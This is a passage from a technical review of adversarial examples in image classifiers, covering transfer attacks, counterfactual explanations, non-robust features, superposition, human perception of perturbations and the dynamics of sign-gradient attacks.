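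*Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls an integration path monotonic if no pixel gets darker on the way from the baseline to the image. A black baseline guarantees this. Other baselines can make the attack change a pixel in the wrong direction, because integrated gradients multiplies the average loss derivative by the pixel's value minus its baseline value. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.3 and an average loss derivative of 2. With a black baseline, the product is $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$, so the attack correctly raises the pixel. With a baseline value of 0.7, the product is $-0.4 \times 2 = -0.8$, so the attack lowers it.

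The tests used a ResNet-18 source and averaged success over seven other networks and five defences. The average was 50.8% with a single black baseline and 13.6% with six arbitrary baselines. Success on the source network also fell, from 100% to 18.6%, because the attack was mostly moving pixels the wrong way. It therefore had little to transfer, so the lower average is weaker evidence than it appears that bad paths ruin transfer.

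A later comparison by Ren and colleagues is more useful. They generated baselines that are never brighter than the image by sorting the pixel values, dividing them into random groups and replacing each value with the lowest in its group. They then added variety by resizing, padding and distorting the image. Some of the resulting paths were non-monotonic, and their conflicting directions hurt transfer. Removing these paths raised average success on the targets from 61.6% to 73.9%, while success on the source stayed at essentially 100%. However, Ren and colleagues attribute the harm to a sign conflict, which doesn't involve the manifold.

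Together these results are good evidence that raw gradients from one network are a poor guide to another. A rival account attributes transfer to features that networks share. The results are weaker evidence about attacks in general, because some attacks don't need transfer. A developer testing a classifier has its weights, and an attacker who can query the target can use a label-only method such as HopSkipJump.

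### One optimisation problem with two uses

The second complaint is about explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions to the people affected. For example, a bank could tell a rejected applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a statement, a program looks for an input $x'$ that minimises

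$$d(x, x') + \lambda\, \ell(f(x'), y'),$$

where $d$ is a distance, $\ell$ is a loss, $y'$ is the desired decision and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Szegedy and colleagues had already used an objective of this form to make adversarial examples. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent, and derive upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be.

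Wachter and colleagues accept that an adversarial example is a counterfactual under another name, but they see two differences. First, they suggest measuring distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. This favours changing a few features, whereas most attacks make small changes to many. Second, a counterfactual should describe a possible world, and they argue that adversarial images fall outside the space of real images.

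In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) reject both the sparsity and the possible-worlds arguments. Changing a single pixel is as sparse as an attack can be, and the change is visible, but it explains nothing. Adversarial images also work in the physical world, where they still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera, so they are dangerous whether or not they explain anything.

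Stutz and colleagues also report evidence against the realism criterion. They found adversarial examples on the manifold as well as off it, including when they had to approximate the manifold with a generative network. Robustness to the on-manifold examples was closely tied to ordinary accuracy on new images, and training on them improved that accuracy. The errors these examples expose may therefore be closer to everyday mistakes.

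According to Browne and Swift, the two cases differ in the meaning of their features. Income means something to a loan applicant, but the redness of one pixel does not. A counterfactual showing that an applicant's race decided a hiring outcome would explain the decision well, even though the decision was bad. For images, they propose stating counterfactuals in terms of a network's internal units, such as "this would have been labelled a car if the unit for hubcaps had been more active". That requires knowing what the units represent, a problem they considered far from solved in 2020.

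Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that meaningful features are not enough. A loan applicant might trick a bank's system by claiming two more pets than she owns. Everyone understands the feature, but the change is still adversarial. He draws the line in the definitions:

- A counterfactual is the closest input that receives a different prediction, whether that prediction is right or wrong.
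- An adversarial example must be misclassified, but only has to be close enough to the original.

In his main argument, he imagines a perfect classifier. One could still search for the nearest image to a given 3 that it labels 9, and the result would be a real 9 that resembles the 3. This classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same. A counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input because a more distant one may include irrelevant changes. If an alternative loan application also switched the applicant's gender, she might wrongly conclude that gender had affected the decision.

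The argument is right about definitions, but it doesn't establish which counterfactuals a person can use. On an undefended image classifier, the nearest input with a different label is usually misclassified, so it is both an adversarial example and a counterfactual. DeepFool and other minimum-norm attacks are, in this sense, approximate methods for finding counterfactuals. Such a counterfactual also describes the classifier accurately, because the classifier would have given a different answer if those pixels had changed slightly. Critics who call it a poor explanation mean that a person learns little from it, which is the problem Browne and Swift address.

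Freiesleben suggests that images are so prone to this because real images fill very little of pixel space and different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with another label is therefore likely to be unlike anything the network saw in training, and the network's answers on such inputs are unreliable. He leaves open, as an empirical question, whether a better distance measure would produce fewer adversarial examples.

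### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

Zaher and colleagues test whether the two cases can be distinguished. They agree with Browne and Swift that realism cannot distinguish them, but argue that the right distance measure can. Their method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), searches for a whole path of images instead of a single endpoint.

PCG works in the latent space of a generator, a network $g$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic image. A second network, the encoder, computes $z$ for a given photograph. To turn a cat into a dog, it encodes the cat photograph as $z_0$ and a real dog photograph as $z_T$, then places intermediate points on a straight line between them. In the main timing test, $T$ was 10.

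The distance comes from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, separate from the classifier that PCG is explaining. Small pixel perturbations have less effect on the features of such a network. If $h_k$ denotes the features in layer $k$ and $N_k$ their number, the cost of a path is

$$E = \frac{T}{2} \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \sum_k \frac{1}{N_k} \big\| h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i)) \big\|_2^2.$$

Squaring the changes penalises sudden jumps. If a feature has to change by 10 in total, a single jump contributes 100 to the sum of squares, while ten equal steps contribute only 10. The search then has two phases:

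1. With both ends fixed, PCG adjusts the intermediate points for 200 steps to minimise $E$. This gives an approximate geodesic, a shortest path under the chosen distance.
2. PCG frees the endpoint and minimises $E + \lambda\, \ell(f(g(z_T)), y')$ for another 300 steps, raising $\lambda$ fivefold every 50 steps. At the same intervals, it looks along the path for the point closest to the original that the classifier already labels "dog", makes it the new endpoint, and fills in the intermediate points again.

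The second phase works back towards the original much as the Brendel–Bethge attack does. The main difference is how each measures closeness.

Zaher and colleagues compared PCG with four other methods that search a generator's latent space. REVISE penalises pixel distance, and VSGD uses only the classification loss. RSGD and RSGD-C correct each step for the way the generator distorts distances. RSGD does this using pixels, and RSGD-C uses an ordinary classifier's features. The results below are for animal photographs. Lower is better in the three distance columns.

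| Method | Label changed | Pixel $\ell_2$ distance | Ordinary-feature distance | Robust-feature distance | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | 0.73 | 1.08 | 2.70 | −0.48 |
| VSGD | 92% | 1.49 | 1.60 | 2.90 | −0.14 |
| RSGD | 96% | 1.32 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| RSGD-C | 94% | 1.45 | 0.65 | 1.75 | 0.05 |
| PCG | 95% | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.74 |

The semantic margin compares each result with training images. It is the average distance to the 16 nearest images from other classes minus the average distance to the 16 nearest from the target class, so a positive value means the result resembles the target class more than the other classes.

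REVISE changes the label most often and makes the smallest pixel changes, so it is the best attack by the usual standards. But it also has the worst semantic margin, which is probably the critics' strongest evidence that label changes and pixel distance cannot identify a meaningful edit.

PCG's lead is harder to interpret because the network that guided its search and the robust Inception-v3 network used in the last two columns both had adversarial training, so they probably respond to similar features. PCG's distance is 82% lower than the next best on robust features but only 18% lower on ordinary ones. It also leads by 0.24 to 0.59 on LPIPS, a standard perceptual distance that does not use robust features, so the shared features don't explain all of its advantage. None of these scores measures whether a person understood the classifier better after seeing the result.

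The comparison also changes both the method and the starting image. PCG starts with a real example of the target class, while the other methods start from the original image. The choice of example matters little, since final images from 15 different starting dog images differed from one another only about a fifth as much as random pairs of dog images do. But having any such example may help, and the other methods had none.

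The results of the other methods also illustrate the problem of on-manifold adversarial examples. A flexible generator can produce an image that changes the label without meaningfully changing the content. Zaher and colleagues define the manifold as everything the generator can produce, and all five methods output generated images. Every failure in the table is therefore on-manifold by that definition, although they describe the outputs of REVISE and VSGD as off-manifold.

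The generator and the robust network can also bias the explanation. PCG can only show changes that the generator can produce, and it avoids those that the robust network measures as large. If the classifier responds to a faint pixel pattern, PCG will tend to show a more dog-like face instead. That image would be easier to understand than an adversarial perturbation, but it could mislead people about what the classifier relies on.

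### Steering a diffusion model

*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) makes changes visible in a different way. Ordinary photographs that classifiers get wrong often contain misleading context. For example, a classifier that has learned to associate sharks with the sea may fail on a shark lying on sand. NatADiff tries to generate images that cause such errors from scratch, using a diffusion model.

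Simply adding the target classifier's gradient at each denoising step tends to produce a normal-looking image with a faint adversarial perturbation, so using a generator doesn't by itself make the change interpretable. NatADiff modifies this procedure by averaging the classifier's scores over several transformed copies of the image, which weakens the signal from fine pixel patterns. It also steers the diffusion model partly towards a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger", so that visible features of the wrong class appear.

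With ResNet-50 as the source, the version that targets the class with the most similar name fooled that network 99.3% of the time and eight other classifiers 64% of the time on average. PGD's images fooled the same eight 7% of the time, barely above their 6% error rate on unaltered photographs. Adversarial training gave two of the eight little protection.

These figures fit the critics' view that meaningful changes transfer better, but PGD can only make a small change to a given photograph, while NatADiff can generate a new image. Adversarial training usually targets small pixel changes, so NatADiff's success does not refute a claim of robustness to them.

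The success rate also depends on the true label. NatADiff counts a success when the classifier's answer differs from the class that the diffusion model was supposed to draw. If a picture contains both a burger and a banana, "banana" is not clearly a mistake. The diffusion model can also fail to draw the intended object correctly. A simpler attack that only adds the classifier's gradient, aimed at random target classes, fooled other networks 31% to 34% of the time with each of three source networks. This suggests that many of the generated images were hard to classify regardless of the attack. Collins and colleagues acknowledge the problem in one case, where they aimed at random classes using a large transformer as the source, and visible artifacts degraded the images and inflated the success rate.

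## The case that noise-like perturbations have structure

A perturbation that looks like noise to a person can still contain information a classifier can use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by training new classifiers on images whose labels matched the perturbation rather than the visible content.

### Training on the "wrong" labels

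They started with an ordinary classifier and its training set. For each image, they picked a target class, ran a small targeted attack until the classifier assigned the image to that class, and stored the result under the target label. A nearly unchanged photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the new training set looks mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

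In one version the targets were random, so the visible content did not indicate the label. In another, each class had one fixed target (all dogs became "cat", for example), so the visible content pointed to the wrong label.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
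| Attacked images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The classifier trained on the fixed-target set scored 43.7% on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, where guessing would score 10%. If it had learned only from the visible content of its training images, it would have learned the wrong label for each class and scored close to zero. It must therefore have learned something from the perturbations that also applies to unperturbed images.

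Ilyas and colleagues explain this with what they call non-robust features. A feature, in their sense, is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst perturbation in the allowed set $S$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

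A non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary images but stops being useful under attack. Suppose an attack can shift any feature by 0.1. A feature that measures visible fur, averaging 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, remains useful after the attack. A faint texture that averages 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs also helps to classify ordinary images, but the attack can reverse its sign. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the classifier learns both features.

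The random-target result is weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests. An attack towards "cat" also raises the fur feature by 0.1. Images labelled "cat" in the random-target set would then average 0.1 on fur and images labelled "dog" −0.1, and a new classifier could learn from this trace of a robust feature. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) attributes at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to such traces. The fixed-target set rules out this explanation, because its dogs labelled "cat" still average −0.9 on fur. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues give this as one of their main reasons for building the set in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019).

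Non-robust features would also explain transfer without invoking the natural-image manifold. If two networks learn the same faint texture, a perturbation that reverses it affects both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from this set.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

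Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples without such features. The attack takes steps that reduce

$$J(f; x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} J(f_i; x, y),$$

where $f$ is the network under attack, $t$ is the wrong class, and $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ are networks of the same design trained from different starting weights. The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong class, while the second keeps the other ten networks at the correct one. A feature that all the networks shared would move all of them, so the attack has to use peculiarities of $f$.

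Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10, using the next class in the list as the target for each class. The last two columns are for the new classifier trained on the attacked images.

| Attack ($\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255) | Success on $f$ | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
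| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled $f$ almost as often as PGD's, but they barely transferred. The new classifier learned only to match the images' visible content to the shifted labels.

In a second experiment, adversarial examples arise even though the data has no faint features to exploit. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values are near −1 or 1, so a simple linear classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet18 was trained until it had memorised 10,000 such images, including the wrong labels, an adversarial change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to alter its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping the training after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier.

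Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They add that Nakkiran's results fit their account of transfer, since classifiers also learned nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer. That reply is fair, but it limits the claim to the perturbations that standard attacks happen to find. Engstrom and colleagues also say their new classifiers followed the perturbations more than the visible content. In Nakkiran's PGD replication, this held under an $\ell_2$ budget (33.2% against 27.3%) but not under the $\ell_\infty$ budget in the table.

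Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, dispute that non-robust features are "useful". They made versions of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then trained networks on them with labels and with three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy of the same method on the original images. The lowest ratio across the methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

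Part of this gap may come from the missing labels. An image in the non-robust set looks like an unrelated picture with a faint signal added, and without labels nothing in the training favours the signal over the picture. The result narrows the sense in which non-robust features are "useful", but they still predict the labels of new images.

### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the label of many different images. According to Jetley and colleagues, the designers of DeepFool made such patterns by combining the perturbations DeepFool found for one image after another. The patterns are typically much larger than a perturbation made for one image, but they work on a large fraction of a dataset and, to some extent, on other architectures. This would not happen if every perturbation were specific to the image it was made for.

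The curvature measurements of Fawzi and colleagues suggest why it does, since the few directions in which the boundary bends sharply are largely the same from image to image. Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance $r$, and the boundary bends towards the image with curvature $\kappa$ along some direction. After the image moves a distance $t$ in that direction, the remaining gap is about $r - \kappa t^2/2$, so the image crosses at

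$$t = \sqrt{2r/\kappa}.$$

With $r = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 2$, this distance is about 0.32, roughly three times the distance to the nearest boundary point, which fits the larger size of universal perturbations. Because $t$ is squared, subtracting the pattern reaches the boundary just as adding it does. Moving along a flat direction never reaches the boundary.

Jetley and colleagues tested these predictions by adding increasing amounts of a given direction to many images. The class scores traced curves of nearly the same shape for each image, shifted up or down. Either adding or subtracting one pattern, which they describe as "stray gashes", changed the classification of a bird to "frog". Flat directions had almost no effect.

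They then showed that networks use the same directions for ordinary classification. A network could often classify an image about as well as before using only a fairly small number of its components along the most curved directions. The flattest directions were of little use. When DeepFool was confined to part of the input space, it needed the smallest perturbations in the parts that mattered most for accuracy.

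If a network classifies images using the same directions that make it vulnerable, a defence cannot discard those directions without losing accuracy. Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs from 227 pixels a side to 200 and enlarged them again before classification. This cut the fooling rate of DeepFool perturbations made for the original network from 100% to 33%, and lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 57.8% to 55.8%. But when the perturbations were made ten times larger, still only about 2% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm, the fooling rate rose to 98%.

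### Features that share too few dimensions

None of this explains why a perturbation has its particular pattern. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., ICML 2026) proposes a mechanism inside the network. A layer with $m$ dimensions can hold at most $m$ features at right angles to one another. Many networks need more features than that. ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 numbers. A network can fit in the extra features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

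The cost is interference. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, measuring feature $j$ gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

An ordinary image activates few features at once, so the sum of their contributions stays small. An attacker can choose a combination of features whose contributions add up. Natural images rarely contain such combinations, so Stevinson and colleagues expect the perturbations that produce them to be off-manifold.

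In a linear toy network they derive the best perturbation exactly. The network compresses the input with a matrix $W_e$ and computes the score of class $c$ as $w_c \cdot W_e x$. For an attack from class $j$ to class $k$, the score difference is

$$z_k - z_j = (w_k - w_j) \cdot W_e (x + \delta).$$

Its gradient with respect to the input is $W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$. As with any linear score under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best perturbation lies along the gradient:

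$$\delta = \epsilon \, \frac{W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)}{\|W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)\|_2}.$$

An input that is evidence for class $i$ therefore changes in proportion to $v_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)$, even if class $i$ is not involved in the attack.

For example, suppose a network represents five classes in two dimensions, with their directions evenly spaced around a circle. Each class has one input, and the correct class is the one with the largest input. The inputs start at 0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The best attack from the first class to the second changes them to 0.586, 0.514, 0.122, 0.1 and 0.078, where the two classes' scores are equal and any further step changes the prediction. The largest changes are to the third and fifth inputs, which belong to unrelated classes. The first input is still clearly the largest, so the correct class is the same. If the attacker could change only the first two inputs,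 the prediction would not switch until those inputs were equal, and at that point the correct class would switch too.

Stevinson and colleagues trained toy networks with 6, 30 and 90 classes, each with a third as many dimensions as classes. The cosine similarity between PGD's perturbations and those the formula predicted was 0.97, 0.96 and 0.92, respectively, compared with 0.00 for random directions. When each class had its own dimension, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples.

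Close agreement is what one would expect here. In a linear network, that gradient is the same everywhere, so an attack that follows gradients could hardly find anything else. (The small departures probably come from the cross-entropy loss, which also involves the other classes.)

The transfer results depend more on what the networks learned. The formula involves only dot products between directions, so two networks have the same best attacks if one network's directions are a rotation of the other's. With independent inputs, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their classes differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. Transfer rose to 33% when the inputs tended to be active in pairs. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned almost identical arrangements and transfer reached 98%.

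### The test on vision transformers

Image classifiers are a harder test, because many nonlinear layers lie between the pixels and the class scores. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the scores. For each successful attack from class $s$ to class $t$, they compared two lists of numbers:

$$a_c = \nabla_x z_c \cdot \delta, \qquad r_c = w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s).$$

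The first quantity estimates how far the perturbation shifts the score of each class $c$. The second comes from the final layer's weights alone. The correlation between the two covers every class except the source and target, whose values the attack largely fixes in advance.

| Dimensions per class in the narrow layer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correlation | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
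| CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100, correlation | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary accuracy | 66.3% | 66.2% | 67.9% | 70.2% |

The correlation rises as the layer narrows, as the theory predicts. But the correlation of 0.89 comes from a network whose layer has only two dimensions, and that network misclassifies four images in ten. At full width, the correlation is 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation.

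The two lists are also related by construction. By the chain rule, $a_c$ equals $w_c \cdot d$, where $d$ is the shift that the gradient predicts in the narrow layer. The lists match whenever $d$ points along $w_t - w_s$, and in two dimensions a successful attack can move in few other directions. The CIFAR-100 results show a real but moderate link, and they are more convincing because the layer has at least 20 dimensions and accuracy hardly varies.

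A narrow layer is not essential. In CIFAR-10 transformers without one, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability and accept that other causes exist.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, use the same mechanism to explain why perturbations look like noise. An attack nudges many features related only by their overlap with the target feature, so their pixel patterns add up to no recognizable image. In their toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, more superposition generally made a network more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Their evidence from a real network, ResNet18, is indirect. Sparse autoencoders, which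 try to split a layer's activity into separate features, reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained versions more accurately, and they take this as a sign of less superposition.

### Seven directions out of 784

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, compute vulnerable directions without running an attack. For each ReLU layer $\ell$, they take the difference between the layer's output $\sigma(z_\ell)$ and its input $z_\ell$, and carry it back to the pixels through the weights of the earlier layers:

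$$\psi_\ell = W_1^{\top} W_2^{\top} \cdots W_\ell^{\top} \big(\sigma(z_\ell) - z_\ell\big).$$

Their MNIST classifier has seven such layers once they rewrite its pooling steps as ReLUs, so each image has seven directions in a 784-dimensional space.

AutoAttack, with a budget of 10% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm, succeeded on 28.01% of the test images. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay in the seven-dimensional subspace cut the success rate by about two thirds, to 9.20%. Removing the part in a random subspace of the same dimension cut it only to 25.42%.

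The small number of dimensions is unsurprising in itself, because if a classifier is nearly linear around an image, a single direction, the gradient of the margin, accounts for the whole effect. The more informative finding is that the formula uses neither the label nor the loss gradient. The directions are specific to each image, unlike those behind universal perturbations, and they don't make a strong attack on their own. Moving straight along them, by up to three times the budget, succeeded on 7.79% of images, compared with 1.88% for random directions. Johnson and Rim tested only MNIST and do not claim that the result extends to larger images.

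### Whether people can read the perturbations

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess a classifier's answers. Several of their eight experiments used "fooling images", patterns made from scratch that a classifier confidently labels as objects. In the first, 200 people saw 48 such images, each with the classifier's label and a random alternative, and chose the classifier's label 74% of the time. Other experiments used handwritten digits with as many as 14% of their pixels changed, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and altered 3D objects. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who beat chance, which was 81% to 98% in the first five experiments.

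Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this measure hides how often people were right. When participants chose among 48 labels, chance was one correct answer in 48, so anyone with two correct answers counted as agreeing with the classifier. By that standard, 45% of blindfolded participants would agree too. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched the classifier on even half of the images. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the average agreement:

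| Images | Choices | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, random alternative | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, classifier's second choice as alternative | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, all labels | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images resembling television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noise patch | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
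| Altered 3D objects | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues also ran their own experiments, with 100 people in each group. In one, participants chose among four labels for each of ten fooling images. When the alternatives were random, participants agreed with the classifier 49.8% of the time, where chance is 25%. Agreement fell to 28.5% when the alternatives shared an obvious feature with the image. For example, the alternatives for an orange curve that the classifier called a volcano were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The effect size, which is the distance from chance divided by the standard deviation between participants, fell from 1.54 to 0.30.

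In another experiment they kept the categories but changed the images. Agreement was well above chance for the most recognisable fooling image in each category (effect size 2.01) and below chance for the least recognisable (effect size 0.99). People therefore seem to make sensible guesses from colour and shape, and how well they do depends on the images and choices they are given.

Most of these images are also unlike the faint perturbations that critics call noise. A fooling image isn't an altered version of another image, and a patch in the corner is plainly visible. The altered digits are more similar to those perturbations, but people beat chance by only five points on them. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that subtle changes to natural photographs influence people too. That suggests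 some overlap between what influences people and classifiers, but a perturbation can influence people's judgement even if they can't tell what it represents.

### Predictable from the weights or meaningful to a person

A perturbation is predictable from the weights if a short calculation on the network gives its pattern in advance. It is meaningful to a person if someone looking at it can tell what it shows or why the label changed. In the five-class example, an exact formula gives the perturbation, but a person who saw the third and fifth inputs change would have no reason to connect those changes with the second class. A person can also recognize what a perturbation shows without knowing the weights. Some of the corner patches that Zhou and Firestone used look like miniature versions of the wrong class.

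Running PGD computes a perturbation from the weights, even when we learn nothing from that perturbation. Being able to predict a perturbation from the weights is therefore evidence of structure only if the prediction rule is simpler than the attack. The formulas of Stevinson and colleagues and of Johnson and Rim meet this standard, but only partly for realistic networks.

The experiment of Ilyas and colleagues shows that a pattern can help to classify new images even if it looks meaningless to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may mistake such features for noise because their eyesight is not sharp enough, or because they cannot take in fine patterns spread across a whole image.

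Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a classifier relies on non-robust features, an explanation that shows only what people can recognise will omit part of what the classifier used, and a complete explanation will be partly unreadable. They conclude that making explanations both readable and accurate requires changing how classifiers are trained. Adversarially trained classifiers do tend to have gradients that people can recognise.

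## Does the irregularity come from the attack or from the classifier?

Critics use "irregular" for two faults. An attack path is unsteady if it turns sharply from one step to the next. A perturbation is noise-like if it raises and lowers neighbouring pixels in no visible pattern. A path can be straight and still end in a noise-like perturbation, as a single FGSM step on an undefended network usually does. Either fault could come from the attack's update rule or from the classifier's gradients. A better attack would fix a fault that comes from the update rule, but only different training or a different architecture would fix one that comes from the classifier.

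### What the sign does to the gradient

The angle between a sign step and the gradient depends on how uneven the derivatives are. Multiplying each entry of the gradient $g$ by its own sign gives its absolute value, and a vector of $n$ signs has length $\sqrt{n}$. If no entry is zero, the cosine of the angle between the sign step and the gradient is therefore

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)}{\|g\|_2\,\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|_2} = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2}.$$

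In the four-pixel example, the $\ell_1$ norm is 2.5 and the $\ell_2$ norm is 1.369, so the cosine is 0.913 and the angle is about 24 degrees. The cosine equals 1 only when all derivatives have the same size, and it falls towards $1/\sqrt{n}$ when one is much larger than the rest. If the derivatives followed a normal distribution around zero, the cosine would be about 0.80.

Real image gradients are less even than that. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, measured average cosines of 0.59 to 0.63 along the path of the iterative sign attack on four ImageNet classifiers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks*, found an average of 0.64 for the first step against three networks combined, over 1,000 images. These values correspond to angles of 50 to 54 degrees. At a cosine of 0.6, only 36% of the step's squared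 length lies along the gradient. The other 64% is at right angles to it and has no first-order effect on the loss. (Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, however, this part costs the attack nothing.)

Attackers can reduce this distortion. Zhang and colleagues give larger steps to pixels with larger derivatives, using 64 levels, which raises the cosine to 0.84. Cheng and colleagues use the gradient itself instead of its sign, rescaled to the length of the sign step, which gives a cosine of 0.98 or 0.99. With Inception v3 as the source, this raised the iterative attack's average success on four other networks from about 22% to 33%. With momentum, the same change raised the cosine from 0.64 to 0.82, but the transfer success rate stayed between 49% and 50%. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which by the tenth step affected 15% of the values with momentum and less than 1% without it.

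It is less clear that the sign causes the noisy appearance. Cheng and colleagues found the results of the two rules hard to tell apart by eye, but they compared attacked photographs, where the image hides much of the perturbation. The perturbations might have looked different from each other if magnified.

### A zigzag that the rule creates

The update rule can certainly make a path unsteady. Suppose a classifier has two input values and the margin

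$$m = 1 - x_1 + 5x_2^2.$$

The attack starts at $(0, 0.05)$ and lowers the margin by moving in the direction $(1, -10x_2)$. A sign step of 0.1 always raises $x_1$ by 0.1. The first step also lowers $x_2$ by 0.1, which takes it past zero to −0.05, and the second returns it to 0.05. A plain gradient step instead multiplies the direction by a fixed rate. At a rate of 0.1, the first step lowers $x_2$ by exactly 0.05, to zero.

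| Step | Sign rule | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0.05) | (0, 0.05) |
| 1 | (0.1, −0.05) | (0.1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.05) | (0.2, 0) |
| 3 | (0.3, −0.05) | (0.3, 0) |

Both attacks use the same classifier and starting point, so the update rule causes the zigzag. The rule also exaggerates how much the gradient turns. Successive gradients on the sign path have a cosine of 0.6, but successive steps are at right angles. The zigzag path is about 40% longer, but both attacks cross the boundary on the eleventh step because nearly all the progress toward it comes from the change in $x_1$.

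At a rate of 0.2, the plain gradient rule also sends $x_2$ back and forth between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. If the margin were linear, neither rule would zigzag at any step size. A zigzag therefore needs both a gradient that turns and a step too long to follow the turn. If a classifier's gradient turns very quickly, any practical step will be too long. Training can affect how quickly the gradient turns. In Durgule's path measurements, gradients were much less steady on one of two networks that differed only in their adversarial training budget.

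### Gradients that change from one input to the next

Depth alone can make a network's gradient change erratically between nearby inputs. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, built untrained networks that map one number to another, with 200 ReLU units in each layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the derivative at one input was almost uncorrelated with the derivative at the next.

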